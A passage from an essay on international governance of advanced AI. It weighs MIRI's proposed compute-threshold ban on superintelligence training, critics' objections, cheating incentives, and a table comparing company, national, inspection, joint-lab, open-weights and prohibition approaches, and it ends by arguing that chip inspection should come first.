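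MIRI drafted a possible version of such a deal in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10²⁴ operations, roughly a twentieth of the estimated total for GPT-4. People could keep using AI already considered safe. Anyone who owned advanced chips with more combined computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to keep them in facilities that inspectors monitor. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to reach the training limit, so smaller collections would pose little danger at first.

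Critics answer that only a very powerful authority could enforce this. Dean Ball, before he joined OpenAI, objected to the 2025 statement, arguing that nobody can prove superintelligence safe without building and testing it. He thought a ban would therefore probably lead to one officially approved project, run by governments that had forbidden everyone else to compete.

Supporters of a ban can reply that enforcing it would take much less power than superintelligence would give its owner. AI inspectors would have no superintelligence to rule anyone with, just as nuclear inspectors have no bombs. The United States and China would each want to catch the other cheating, so neither would control enforcement alone. The ban would also cover only a few thousand large data centres full of expensive chips, not ordinary computers. Without an enforced ban, one company or government may end up with far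 more power than any inspectorate would have.

I find this reply convincing for the first few years but less so later, because training methods improve. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. After four years at that rate, 16 chips could do in about four weeks what would have taken them five years. The coalition would have to keep lowering its limits and inspecting smaller computers, or stop the improvements. MIRI's draft therefore also restricts research that could lead to superintelligence. Governments would then have to watch what scientists study and publish, a power they could easily abuse.

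A ban also rewards cheating. If everyone else has stopped, a government with a secret project doesn't need to hurry, and its lead grows until someone finds out. A ban also wouldn't affect the AI that companies and armies already have, which may be enough to take power in some of the ways that don't require superintelligence.

### Comparing the options

The table adds competing companies and a single national project to the options above. The entries are judgements, and most depend on how well people carry out the plan.

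| | Legitimacy | Competence | Accountability | Safety under competition | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competing companies | Weak, since nobody elected them | Strong | Partial, through courts, customers and rivals | Weak, because caution costs them their lead | Fair while several are level |
| National project | Fair at home, weak abroad | Good if it can hire the companies' researchers | Weak if it is secret | Better at home, perhaps worse abroad | Poor |
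| International inspectors | Good if most countries have a say | Unproven | Good unless the leaders have vetoes | Good if the leaders join | Good |
| Joint laboratory | Good among members | Potentially strong | Weak if the host can take over | Strong if it has no rival | Poor, with no independent project left |
| Open weights for everyone | Mixed, since bystanders never agreed to the risk | Very uneven | Weak, because misuse is hard to trace | Weak | None once the weights are out |
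| Prohibition | Good with wide public support | Needs skilled inspectors | Depends on who watches the inspectors | Strong if everyone complies, dangerous if one cheats | Good, because governments can lift it |

Governments could combine these approaches. They could let anyone publish models below a certain capability, inspect the companies that go above it, and forbid superintelligence until the public and most scientists are satisfied. OpenAI's 2023 proposal would leave companies and open-source projects free to develop models below a capability threshold.

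Inspection should come first, because most of the other international plans depend on it. Members of a joint laboratory need to know whether somebody outside is building a rival, and a ban cannot work if nobody can detect cheating. Inspection is also easier to undo than a merger of the world's laboratories. Governments that disagree about whether anyone should build superintelligence could still agree to register large collections of chips and let foreign inspectors see what the chips' owners train on them. The American and Chinese governments have not announced anything like this.
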